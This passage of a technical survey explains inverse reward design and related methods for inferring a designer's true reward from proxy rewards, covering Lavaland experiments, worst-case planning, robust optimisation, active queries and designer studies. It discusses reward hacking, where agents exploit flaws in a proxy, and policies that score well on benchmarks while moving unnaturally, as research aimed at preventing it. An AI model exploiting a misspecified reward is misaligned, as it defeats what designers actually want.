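Alice's own lava weight has no effect either. If she had written w2, with its penalty of 10, the robot would still have taken P in training, and the posterior would be the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend reward functions that lead to similar training behaviour to count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. That makes sense if Alice never thought about lava and the weight is an accident, but if she did think about it, the method discards the most useful number in her reward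 function.

The formula also gives exact ties less often than this principle suggests. P also scores higher under a candidate with a grass weight of −2, but Alice would write w1 with probability 0.495 if that candidate were true and 0.422 if w1 were true. Taking Q would be a worse mistake with a weight of −2, so avoiding it is slightly better evidence for a strong dislike of grass than for the mild dislike she wrote down.

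### Why the posterior is doubly intractable

When the evidence is a demonstrated action, one planning run for candidate w gives the Q-values of all the available actions, and the normalising constant is a sum over those few actions. In inverse reward design, the sum is over all possible proxies, and each term requires its own planning run to find φ(v′). If the designer could have written a million proxies, a million planning runs are needed before any candidate has a probability.

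Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't remove the problem, because Z(w) depends on the candidate and so it doesn't cancel. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable. Hoegerman and Losey apply the term to Bayesian reward learning more broadly, since a robot that learns from whole trajectories has to consider all possible trajectories as well as all possible rewards.

One thing makes inverse reward design easier than it looks. The feature counts φ(v′) depend on the proxy and the training environment but not on w, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample N proxies, plan with each, store the feature counts, and replace the full sum with

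Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ(w)) + Σ exp(β w·φ(vᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the sampled proxies. The extra term at the front treats the candidate w as one more proxy that the designer could have written. It costs a further planning run per candidate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report only that it helped in practice.

The worked example suggests why. Suppose the sample contains w1 and w2 but not w3. Both lead to path P, so without the extra term all three candidates give Alice's choice a probability of one half, and the evidence against w3 disappears. With the extra term, the sum for w3 includes the path worth −1 that she passed up, and its posterior falls to 0.010, close to the exact 0.008.

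The formula differs between versions of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. One version prints the extra term as w·φ(w), without the exponential, and the conference proceedings version keeps the exponential but omits β. A corrected version has both, and implementations should use it. In the example, leaving out the exponential would make Ẑ(w1) about −6 and the calculated probability of w1 negative.

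The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β,

where ξ runs over all the trajectories possible in the training environment. This turns the problem into maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, in which a demonstrator shows each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The robot plans with Alice's proxy, records the resulting feature counts, and then proceeds as if she had given β demonstrations with exactly those counts. The better she is at reward design, the more demonstrations the robot pretends to have.

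In the worked example this gives posteriors of 0.498, 0.498 and 0.005, almost the same as the exact answer. The two methods can differ more when Alice has a narrow choice of proxies. Suppose a third training path would have been excellent under w, but none of the proxies she could write leads the robot to take it. The path's absence does not count against w in the exact model, because Alice had no way to produce that path, but it does in the version with pretended demonstrations, because a demonstrator could have shown it.

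Both normalising constants avoid the 2007 formula's bias towards rewards that are high everywhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant vector to the features of every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged. The shift multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by the same factor, which cancels.

### Planning for the worst case

Choosing the robot's path by maximising expected reward under the posterior is the same as planning for the mean reward, so it ignores how much the candidate reward functions differ.

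In the test environment of the worked example, one path takes 3 steps and crosses a lava cell, and a safe path takes 8 steps. The mean lava weight is 0.496 × −10 = −4.96, so the lava path is worth −7.96 on average and the safe path −8, and the mean-reward robot crosses the lava. Compared with the safe path, crossing gains 5 if lava is harmless and loses 5 if w2 is right. These outcomes are almost equally likely, and w3, under which lava is also harmless, makes crossing slightly better on average. The robot would make the same choice if Alice had written the penalty of 10 herself.

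Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and pick the trajectory that does best under the least favourable of them:

choose ξ to maximise min w·φ(ξ), with the minimum over the sampled weights.

The lava path is worth −13 at worst and the safe path −8, so the robot takes the safe path.

Once a candidate reward function is in the sample, its probability no longer matters. A candidate with a posterior probability of 0.008 is missing from most sets of 10 samples but present in nearly every set of 1,000, so the robot's caution depends on the number of samples.

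The planner can take the worst case over the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Suppose one candidate reward function gives mud −10 and gravel 0, and another gives mud 0 and gravel −10. A path over one cell of each is worth −10 under both candidates, so its worst case over the whole trajectory is −10. Taken step by step, the worst case is −20, lower than under either candidate, because the minimum uses the first candidate for the mud and the second for the gravel. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, but it is easier to plan with because it assigns a fixed reward to each state. The trajectory-wide version does not, so ordinary planning no longer applies, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a linear programming method instead.

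The other choice is the reference point. Adding a constant to all of a candidate's rewards makes no difference to a planner that maximises expected reward, but it can change the decision under a worst-case rule if the constant differs between candidates. If rewards in the example are measured relative to the lava path, that path is worth 0 under all three candidates, and the safe path is worth −5 under w1 and w3 and +5 under w2. The safe path's worst case is then −5, below the lava path's 0, so a robot following the worst-case rule drives through the lava.

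Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider three reference points:

- The starting state. If it is worth 0 under every candidate, a robot that is very unsure about everything else tends to stay where it is.
- The average feature counts from training. The robot then falls back on behaviour that resembles what the proxy produced there.
- The logarithm of the sum over trajectories used for the pretended demonstrations. Subtracting it makes the robot prefer paths that compare well with the alternatives under every candidate.

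In the worked example, the reference is path P from training. The lava path is then worth −7 at worst and the safe path −2, so the robot avoids the lava.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds they call Lavaland. The true reward favoured reaching the target quickly, staying off grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava, laid out so that neighbouring cells tended to have the same terrain.

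There were four conditions. In the first two, the robot had features that directly indicated the terrain.

1. *Side effects.* The robot has a separate feature for lava, but there was no lava in training, so the proxy's lava weight had no effect there.
2. *Reward hacking.* The robot has two sensors, each with three features for grass, dirt and target. They always agree in training. In the test maps, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
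3. *Raw observations.* The robot has no terrain features. Each terrain type instead produces a noisy vector of 50 numbers with its own mean and variance. The designer gives the target 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and fits a linear function to 1,000 examples of these terrains to predict the reward from the numbers.
4. *Classifier features.* The designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attaches the same three rewards to the labels.

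The last two conditions are harder because the robot has no feature for lava. Its only clue is that the 50 numbers are unfamiliar, so the plausible reward functions can assign them different rewards.

The experiment compared a robot that maximised the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design, with either sampled proxies or pretended demonstrations, and then planned for the worst case. The measure was the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

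Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the planner through a preliminary comparison in the side-effect and reward-hacking conditions. Taking the worst case at each step made the largest difference and was much more robust than taking it over the whole trajectory. They think this is because the posterior is approximate. Stepwise minimisation requires the sample to contain one set of weights that is pessimistic about lava, another that is pessimistic about grass, and so on, whereas minimising over the whole trajectory requires a single set that is pessimistic about every terrain at once, which a small sample may not contain. Average feature counts from training were the best reference point, probably because the training and test maps were so similar. They expect the best reference point to vary from task to task.

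In the main experiment, inverse reward design reduced entries into lava in both conditions with terrain features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the robot reliably avoided the problem there. The results were similar with raw observations, even though neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava.

Classifier features were much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier has to give each lava cell one of its three labels, and with several lava cells on a map it has a good chance of labelling at least one as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the proxy rewards the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw numbers, while the inference looks for a reward that is. The inference therefore has to find a linear reward that reproduces the training behaviour, as well as work out how uncertain that reward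 is. Finding a match is easy when the proxy is itself linear in the raw numbers.

These results show that the posterior is uncertain in the right places, which is most of what the method is meant to achieve. They show little about how that uncertainty affects the robot's ability to reach the target, because the measure counts only lava entries. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The experiment also did not test the assumption about how designers behave, which the rest of the method depends on, because no person designed a reward function for it. In the first two conditions, a program picked the proxy at random.

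### Unknown good things, and other limits

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. If the lava in the worked example were gold, which Alice also forgot to put in the training environment, and the candidates valued it at anything from −10 to +10, the robot would walk around it for the same reason it walks around lava. The proxy provides no information about either, so further inference from the same proxy would not help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the posterior well.

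"Inverse Reward Design" names three other limits. One is that inference requires solving planning problems explicitly, which is a bottleneck in anything larger than a gridworld. The paper suggests getting around this with approximate planners or with agents that have learned to adapt quickly to new rewards.

The rewards are also linear in the features, and the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the features in Lavaland were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would express "avoid lava, prefer dirt to grass, seek the target". The posterior would then spread over reward functions that are all wrong, and the least favourable of them might not give low reward to the cells the agent should avoid.

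Finally, the simple model of the designer's mistakes treats errors as random and independent, so bad proxies are merely less likely than good ones. But people also make systematic errors. If Alice always underestimates how much time her robot will lose on detours, her second and third proxies will contain the same mistake, yet they will count as further evidence under a model that assumes independent errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned studies with human designers to investigate this.

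### Robust optimisation without a posterior

Worst-case planning uses only the set of plausible rewards, not their probabilities, so one could define the set directly and skip the inference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) does this using a proxy reward, a reference policy that behaves acceptably, and a number r. The method needs no prior, model of the designer or normalising constant.

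The number r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced this definition in 2025 and defined reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy earns. As a remedy, they proposed maximising the proxy with a penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

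Liu and colleagues instead look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function among all those whose correlation with the proxy is r. They derive this worst case in closed form. Scale the proxy R so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and do the same for the unknown true reward. The worst-case value of a policy is then

r E[R] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E[R]²),

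where E[R] is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much the policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of the reference policy. The formula credits the policy with a fraction r of its proxy reward, and subtracts a penalty for unusual behaviour that the proxy reward does not account for.

Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often among four actions, and the proxy gives +1 to A and B and −1 to C and D. One new policy always chooses A, and another alternates between A and B. Both earn a proxy reward of 1. For the alternating policy, χ² is 1 and the penalty is zero, so with r = 0.6 the worst case is 0.6. For the policy that always chooses A, χ² is 3 and the worst case is 0.6 − 0.8 × √2 = −0.53. The true reward could be low for A and high for B without changing the correlation, and alternating between the two hedges against that possibility.

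If the true reward has correlation r with the proxy, and the policy visits only states and actions that the reference policy also visits, then its true improvement over the reference policy is at least this worst-case value. The guarantee does not cover states and actions the reference policy never visits, because the correlation does not constrain rewards there, so the worst-case reward has no lower limit. In inverse reward design, the prior sets a lower limit, which was −10 for lava in the worked example. Under the correlation assumption, unfamiliar terrain is in theory infinitely bad, so the agent can never reach the gold.

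In familiar states, the approach can be less pessimistic than Lavaland's stepwise planner, because the least favourable reward has to keep its mean, its variance and its correlation with the proxy, and so cannot be as bad as possible in every state at once. This resembles taking the worst case over a whole trajectory. Liu and colleagues also have a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features with non-negative weights. This version rules out many implausible rewards and lets an engineer see which features the least favourable reward exploits.

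Liu and colleagues compared the general version with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and tomato watering, and in training a language model from human feedback. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, which has a large weight in the true reward. They did not test the version with known features on the glucose and language-model tasks, where the rewards depend on a single feature. The new policies had better worst-case returns than the older method, and their true returns were competitive. The worst-case result is unsurprising, because the new policies were trained to maximise worst-case return at the same value of r. In a more informative test on the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights at each of several correlation levels, using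 features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacked. The general version had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. The version with known features lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features it had not seen in training.

Part of the improvement came from better estimation. The worst-case formula uses the ratio between how often the new policy and the reference policy visit each state-action pair, which a neural network estimates. When Liu and colleagues trained this network more thoroughly, the older method also made far fewer visits to pairs that the reference policy never reached. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network detected no such visits under any policy, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed them.

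The number r plays the role that the prior and β play in inverse reward design, and it is no easier to set. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They trained policies at several values of r and kept the value with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. Their set of rewards is also fixed before training. Bayes' rule can be applied again to update a posterior with a second proxy or an answer from the designer, whereas Liu and colleagues leave the use of new information to future work.

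### How much one proxy can tell

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a highly capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a reward function the designer fixed in advance. They derive a lower bound on how many bits of information about the true reward this function must contain to keep the outcome above a safety threshold. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the difficulty of identifying a single safe outcome. The second is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, since a designer who does not know what will be possible has to specify many safe outcomes in case the first ones are out of reach.

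The bound is about 2.3 million bits if true rewards run up to 1, the threshold is 0.5, maximising an arbitrary reward function would earn about 0.01, and any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. For a coding agent at an electricity company, Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

Alice's proxy has a handful of weights. The posterior mean is calculated from that proxy and the prior, so it cannot contain more information about her wishes than the proxy does. However, the bound assumes that each outcome's reward is independent of the others (or, in an extension, that outcomes fall into groups with independent rewards). Rewards that are weighted sums of features are not independent in this way, because one lava weight fixes the value of every path that crosses lava, and a few numbers are enough to specify the whole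 reward function. How far the result applies to inverse reward design therefore depends on how much the features leave out of what the designer cares about.

Marklund and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to limit how hard the agent optimises, for instance by keeping it close to a base policy. They prove that a suitable limit can make even a very uninformative proxy useful. Liu and colleagues' reference policy and the training feature counts in Lavaland have a similar effect. The second remedy is to keep updating the reward function while the agent works, using the designer's reactions and her answers about outcomes that are still in doubt.

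## From 2018: several reward functions, and questions to the designer

A designer's final reward function shows which behaviour she thought best in the training environment, but it reveals very little about how she would rank the others. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, illustrates this with a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay $5 more to avoid a stop and $3 more to avoid an overnight flight. Suppose the training environment offers three flights.

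| Price | Stops | Overnight | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | yes | −14 |
| $7 | 0 | yes | −10 |
| $8 | 1 | no | −13 |

Alice first writes a weight of −1 per dollar, and the program buys the $6 ticket. She adds −5 per stop, the program buys the $7 ticket, and she makes no further changes, without having thought about overnight flights. If her weights for price and stops are right, the $7 flight is the best of the three for any overnight penalty below 6, including zero. Later the program must choose between two nonstop flights, a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight. The right choice depends on whether the penalty is above or below 2, which her proxy does not determine. Asking her to design another reward function for the same three flights would not help, because she would still aim for the $7 ticket. Better evidence has to come from other environments, or from choices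 between flights that are not the best.

### A separate reward function for each environment

Designers usually tune one reward function until it works in all their training environments, but a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes accounts from eight research groups of how they arrived at their published reward functions. All eight had written a weighted sum of features and adjusted it by trial and error until the learned policy was good enough.

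Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy vᵢ for each environment i. They then multiplied the 2017 likelihoods for the single proxies:

P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) Π exp(β w·φᵢ(vᵢ)) / Zᵢ(w),

where φᵢ(vᵢ) stands for the feature counts when the robot plans with vᵢ in environment i. The product is valid if the designer bases each proxy only on what she wants and on the environment in front of her, and not on her earlier proxies.

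The proxies may differ greatly. Suppose one kitchen contains a vase but no person, so the designer gives the vase a penalty of 5 and leaves the weight for hitting a person at 0. In a second kitchen, with a person and no vase, she does the reverse. Averaging the two proxies would halve both penalties, but the zeros don't affect the product of likelihoods, for the same reason that Alice's lava weight had no effect in the 2017 example.

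Ratner and colleagues estimate each normalising constant from K randomly drawn proxies u₁ to u_K, as in the 2017 method but without the extra term for w itself:

Ẑᵢ(w) = (1/K) Σ exp(β w·φᵢ(uₖ)).

They draw samples from the posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, the simple kind of Markov chain Monte Carlo described earlier. It moves from the current weights w to proposed weights w′ with probability min(1, ρ), where

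ρ = P(w′)/P(w) × Π exp(β (w′ − w)·φᵢ(vᵢ)) Ẑᵢ(w)/Ẑᵢ(w′).

Without the extra term, all the feature counts can be stored beforehand, and the sampler needs no further planning. The robot then acts on the posterior mean.

Ratner and colleagues compared this with ordinary joint design in two user studies, with participants recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first, 30 people used sliders to set weights for five grid worlds, none of which contained every type of terrain. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. The studies measured quality by regret, the true reward a robot loses by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one, in environments the participants had not seen.

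Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4 per cent less time than joint design and led to 69.8 per cent less regret, and participants found it easier. Part of the reduction in regret might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from designing separately, so Ratner and colleagues also ran the inference on the jointly designed reward functions. This reduced the regret from joint design in the grid worlds, but separate design still did better in both studies.

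Further studies on grid worlds showed when the method helps most. With five terrain types in total, it had a clear advantage over joint design when each environment contained three or four of them. The two methods did about equally well when each environment contained only two types, which makes the trade-offs trivial, or all five, which leaves the designer with the full problem every time. People took longer on environments where few reward functions produce the desired path, but these environments also led to lower regret, because a proxy that works there is more likely to be close to the true reward.

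All of these participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, so the studies measure how well people can find weights for a known behaviour. A working designer often also has to decide what the right behaviour is.

### When two reward functions conflict

Multiplying likelihoods can go wrong if the model of the designer is wrong. Suppose the first proxy has probability 0.9 under candidate A and the second has probability 0.001. These probabilities are reversed under B, and both are 0.05 under C. The products are 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.0025, so with a uniform prior C gets a posterior probability of 0.58, even though both proxies are improbable under C.

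Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, proposed a more cautious way to combine two reward functions in such cases. Their method draws a random fraction b and simulates a set of trajectories. An agent following the first reward function generates a fraction b of them, and an agent following the second generates the rest. The method then fits a single reward function to the whole set by inverse reinforcement learning. Repeating this with new values of b gives a distribution of reward functions that lead to behaviour between those produced by the two originals. Krasheninnikov et al. prove that an agent following any reward function in this distribution earns at least as much true reward as it would following the worse of the two originals.

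The method needs a full run of inverse reinforcement learning for every sample. Its distribution also leaves out reward functions that take some weights from one source and some from the other, which matters if each source is wrong about different features. A variant includes these but gives less definite guidance on how to act. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested both only in a small cooking grid world. When one source favoured cake and the other toast, the best behaviour was to make dough, which can be used for either, and then wait. With these two methods, the stronger preference overrode the weaker one less often than with the alternatives, but the agent sometimes did nothing at all.

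### Choosing from a few reward functions

Mindermann and colleagues keep one training environment and restrict the designer's options instead. In the flight example, they might offer Alice two reward functions that both ignore stops. One counts only the price and leads to the $6 ticket. The other also has an overnight penalty of 3 and leads to the $8 ticket. Alice would like neither flight, but she prefers the $8 one. If her weights for price and stops are known and she makes no mistake, the program can infer that her overnight penalty is above 2, which is the fact it needed for its later purchase.

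To find good questions automatically, they choose the set of options Q that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the true reward the most. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, H, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected reduction is

H(w) − E[H(w | v)],

where v is the designer's answer and the expectation is over the answers she might give. Computing this directly requires a new posterior over all candidate rewards for each possible answer. But H(w) − E[H(w | v)] equals H(w) + H(v) − H(w, v), where H(w, v) is the entropy of the pair. That expression treats w and v alike, so one can swap them:

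information gain = H(v) − E[H(v | w)].

The entropies are now over a handful of answers. H(v) is high when the program cannot predict the answer. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the true reward were known, such as when two options are equally good and Alice has to pick at random.

Suppose the program knows her weights for price and stops, considers overnight penalties of 0 and 3 equally likely, and assumes β = 1. Asking her to choose between two reward functions that lead to the $6 and $8 tickets gives an expected 0.30 bits of information. Offering one reward function for each of the three flights gives only 0.02 bits, because she will almost certainly choose the one that leads to the $7 ticket, whichever penalty is correct. A larger set of options can therefore be less informative, and ordinary inverse reward design offers the largest set.

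Mindermann and colleagues use two kinds of query. A discrete query is a short list of complete reward functions. A feature query fixes most of the weights and lets the designer set the rest, for example with a slider, while she watches the effect on behaviour. The fixed weights need sensible values because the behaviour she sees depends on all the weights together. With one free weight, the program treats the slider as having nine positions when it computes the information gain.

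Searching every discrete query would take too long, because a pool of 100 reward functions contains about 75 million sets of five. The program instead builds a query greedily. It starts with one reward function and repeatedly adds the one that raises the information gain most, until the list is full. This takes at most 500 evaluations. For feature queries, it picks the free features greedily and can tune the fixed weights by gradient descent through the planner.

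The pool also removes planning from the conversation with the designer. Before the first question, the program draws the pool at random, plans with each member in the training environment and stores the resulting feature counts. If Alice then picks v from the list Q, the likelihood of a candidate w is

exp(β w·φ(v)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(v′)),

with the sum over the few members of Q. Every term uses stored feature counts, so 100 planning runs are enough to test a million candidate rewards against any number of answers. A small pool loses little, because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Feature queries with tuned weights go outside the pool and do need new planning, which took a few seconds per query on one graphics processor.

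### Twenty questions, and a confident mistake

The tests used two tasks. In one, the program chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. The features were the distances to the objects. Most experiments used a million candidate rewards, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. After each of 20 queries, Mindermann and colleagues measured the regret of planning with the posterior mean in 100 new environments.

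Actively chosen queries led to much lower regret than random ones, and greedy selection did as well as a search through 10,000 random queries. In a separate test of query sizes, with 10,000 candidates, large queries were better at first because they quickly reveal the best behaviour in the training environment. After five queries, even randomly chosen small ones did better than inverse reward design with all options available, where repeating the same choice added little information.

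In the most instructive experiment, the true reward was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for pairs of features, but the designer only answered questions about weighted sums. Feature queries still worked well when the candidates included quadratic rewards. They can work because the designer uses her true reward to judge the behaviour a proxy leads to, whatever form the proxy has.

When the inference assumed that the true reward was linear, the posterior had low entropy but the regret in new environments was high. Bayes' rule compares candidates only with one another, so even if all of them are wrong, more answers concentrate the probability on those that fit least badly. A program that stopped asking questions once its uncertainty was low would stop with the wrong reward. Planning for the worst case among the sampled rewards would give little protection, because the samples would largely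 agree.

### Searching for environments where the proxy fails

Ratner and colleagues took the training environments as given and left the choice of a good subset to future work. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the program choose the next environment. The designer writes a proxy reward, the program proposes an environment where that proxy might fail, and the designer either revises the proxy or writes a new one for that environment alone.

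The program represents its posterior by 500 sampled rewards, called particles. To propose an environment, it does the following.

1. Draw 64 candidate environments at random from the development set.
2. In each one, plan with all 500 particles.
3. Suppose that one of the particles is the true reward and that the designer writes exactly that as her next proxy. Compute the posterior that would follow, and its entropy.
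4. Average the entropy over the particles, and propose the environment with the lowest average.

This amounts to maximising information gain, without searching for failures directly. But an environment is informative when the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour there, and the current proxy has a good chance of being wrong in such an environment.

Each proposal requires 64 × 500 = 32,000 planning runs. He and Dragan's simulator was simple and differentiable, so they could plan 500 trajectories at once, at 158 per second, and finish in about four minutes. Planning one trajectory at a time, at 2.6 per second, would take almost three and a half hours. They call the approach intractable if every plan requires a full reinforcement learning run.

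He and Dragan also reduced the planning needed to compute the normalising constant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had added a term for what the designer would have achieved by writing the candidate w itself. He and Dragan kept the term but used the feature counts of the proxy she actually wrote, which avoids a planning run. The original term was useful because it counted against w if she had passed up a better result by not writing it, and their version loses that effect.

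The test simulated a car merging into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones, using a reward function with six weights. The development set held 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones, and the test arrangements placed the other cars closer. With simulated designers, the information-gain method led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Choosing crowded roads worked poorly because earlier proxies had usually dealt with them already. One proposed environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function led to a crash.

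He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design reward functions over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan measured how often the car broke seven rules, such as leaving the road, speeding or hitting something. The information-gain method led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the car's behaviour in its proposed environments as worse, which is the method's aim at that stage. In some of these environments the car broke none of the rules but narrowly missed another vehicle, so a search for rule violations would not have found these environments.

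When the designer revises one proxy to work in all environments so far, the method treats every revision as independent evidence. It therefore counts her behaviour in the first environment again in each round, although she may just have left those weights alone. This can make the posterior too confident. Ratner and colleagues' method avoids this by using a separate proxy for each new environment.

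### Newer methods for choosing environments

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the search for environments to another kind of evidence, people's comparisons of two trajectories. For a given environment, the program samples varied weights from the posterior, plans a trajectory with each and picks the most informative pair. An outer search varies the environment, for instance by changing the surface of a road or moving objects on a table. It uses a Gaussian process to predict which changes are worth trying, so the program does not have to plan in every possible environment.

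Twenty-five people tested this on a robot arm and a delivery robot, answering six questions per task. The median correlation between the inferred and intended rewards was 0.97 for the arm and 0.78 for the delivery robot. Random trajectories in random environments gave 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference for the arm was not statistically significant. Tung and colleagues had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the arm away from electronics, so these figures also measure how well people can communicate a known goal. The nested search still takes a lot of computation, which they name as the main limitation.

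Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose which environments an expert demonstrates in. They use confidence regions instead of a Bayesian posterior, but similarly request demonstrations where they would add most to what is known. After a warm-up through all the environments in turn, the bound on regret shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available.

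With 100 random mazes, active choice reached the same worst-case regret after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The theorem does not cover the version used here, which had no warm-up. The program often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no reachable cell was worth more than another.

### Real designers

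Mindermann and colleagues simulated the designer with the same Boltzmann formula and the same β, 0.5, that the inference used. The simulated designers in He and Dragan's experiments followed the same formula with a lower β. Such experiments can show that a question is informative if designers behave as the model assumes, but they cannot test that assumption.

The simple model of the designer's mistakes leaves out a systematic error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that the experts they observed typically set rewards by judging how good each action was in each state. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over time, so rewards chosen this way can lead to behaviour nobody wanted.

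Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing, using an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Five saw only the total reward that their weights gave each clip, and agents trained on their final reward functions landed on the pad in 20 per cent of attempts on average. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences, and their agents succeeded in 63 per cent. The two groups made about 50 and 44 adjustments per person, respectively. The groups are small, but the gap suggests that the reliability of a proxy depends heavily on what the designer can see while writing it. No participant could watch an agent trained on their weights, whereas inverse reward design assumes that the designer's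 choice reflects the behaviour her proxy produces.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) comes closer to a discrete query. Over four rounds, practitioners chose between reward functions in a version of the hunger-and-thirst grid world. They chose on behalf of an expert whose ranking of 12 trajectories they had studied. That ranking came from a task score, so even here nobody expressed their own preference.

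The designer is increasingly a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward functions as code, a program trains a policy with each, and the language model revises them using the results. Most of the reward functions are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. These methods typically keep the candidates with the best benchmark score, or the best rating from a model that watches the video. The final reward function is therefore evidence about that score or rating, and only indirectly about what a person wants, which can be very different. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reference reward, but human raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine.

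### Features that no environment contains

More proxy reward functions or better questions cannot reveal the weight of a feature that never varies in the environments the designer sees. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this for the lava that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left out of training, and suggest designing environments to address it. The search proposed by He and Dragan helps only if the development set already contains the feature, and they warn that the robot may otherwise fail unexpectedly after deployment.

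Villin and colleagues prove a version of this limit. They split the regret in a new environment into two parts. The first shrinks as the expert gives more demonstrations. The second comes from combinations of reward weights that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones, and more demonstrations don't change the bound on it. If Alice only sees daytime flights, her choices will never reveal the overnight penalty, so somebody has to think of asking her about it.

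## From 2019: predicting how untried reward parameters will perform

He and Dragan's search for informative environments needed 32,000 planning runs per proposal, which is feasible only when each run takes little compute. If each candidate reward requires a full reinforcement learning run, an engineer may have enough compute for only a few dozen or a few hundred. The engineer can get more out of these runs by recording each set of reward parameters with the performance it led to, and fitting a statistical surrogate model to these pairs. The surrogate predicts the result of the next planning run with little compute, and helps the engineer choose which parameters to try next.

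### Gaussian processes and expected improvement

The usual surrogate, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), is a Gaussian process. Levine and colleagues used one in 2011 to model reward as a function of features. Here it models measured performance as a function of the reward weights w. It starts from a typical score m and a kernel k(w, w′), which sets how closely the scores at w and w′ should move together. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

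k(w, w′) = v exp(−‖w − w′‖² / 2l²),

where v is the variance of the scores before any runs, and the length scale l sets how far a result carries to other weights.

After some runs with scores y, the prediction at an untried w is a normal distribution with

mean μ = m + kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance σ² = k(w, w) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k.

Here k without brackets is the list of kernel values between w and the weights already tried, K is the matrix of kernel values among those weights, I is the identity matrix and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. The mean shifts towards the scores of runs with nearby weights. The variance is small near weights already tried and returns to v far from them.

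Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to choose the next run. It often picks the w with the highest expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which the new score would exceed the best score so far, y*, counting any shortfall as zero:

EI(w) = σ [z F(z) + f(z)], with z = (μ − y*)/σ,

where F and f are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. The program then trains with that w, measures the score, updates the Gaussian process and repeats.

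The following numbers are invented for illustration. A reward function has one free weight. Training with a weight of 0 gave a score of 40, and training with 2 gave 60. The typical score is 50 with a standard deviation of 20, the length scale is 1 and there is no noise.

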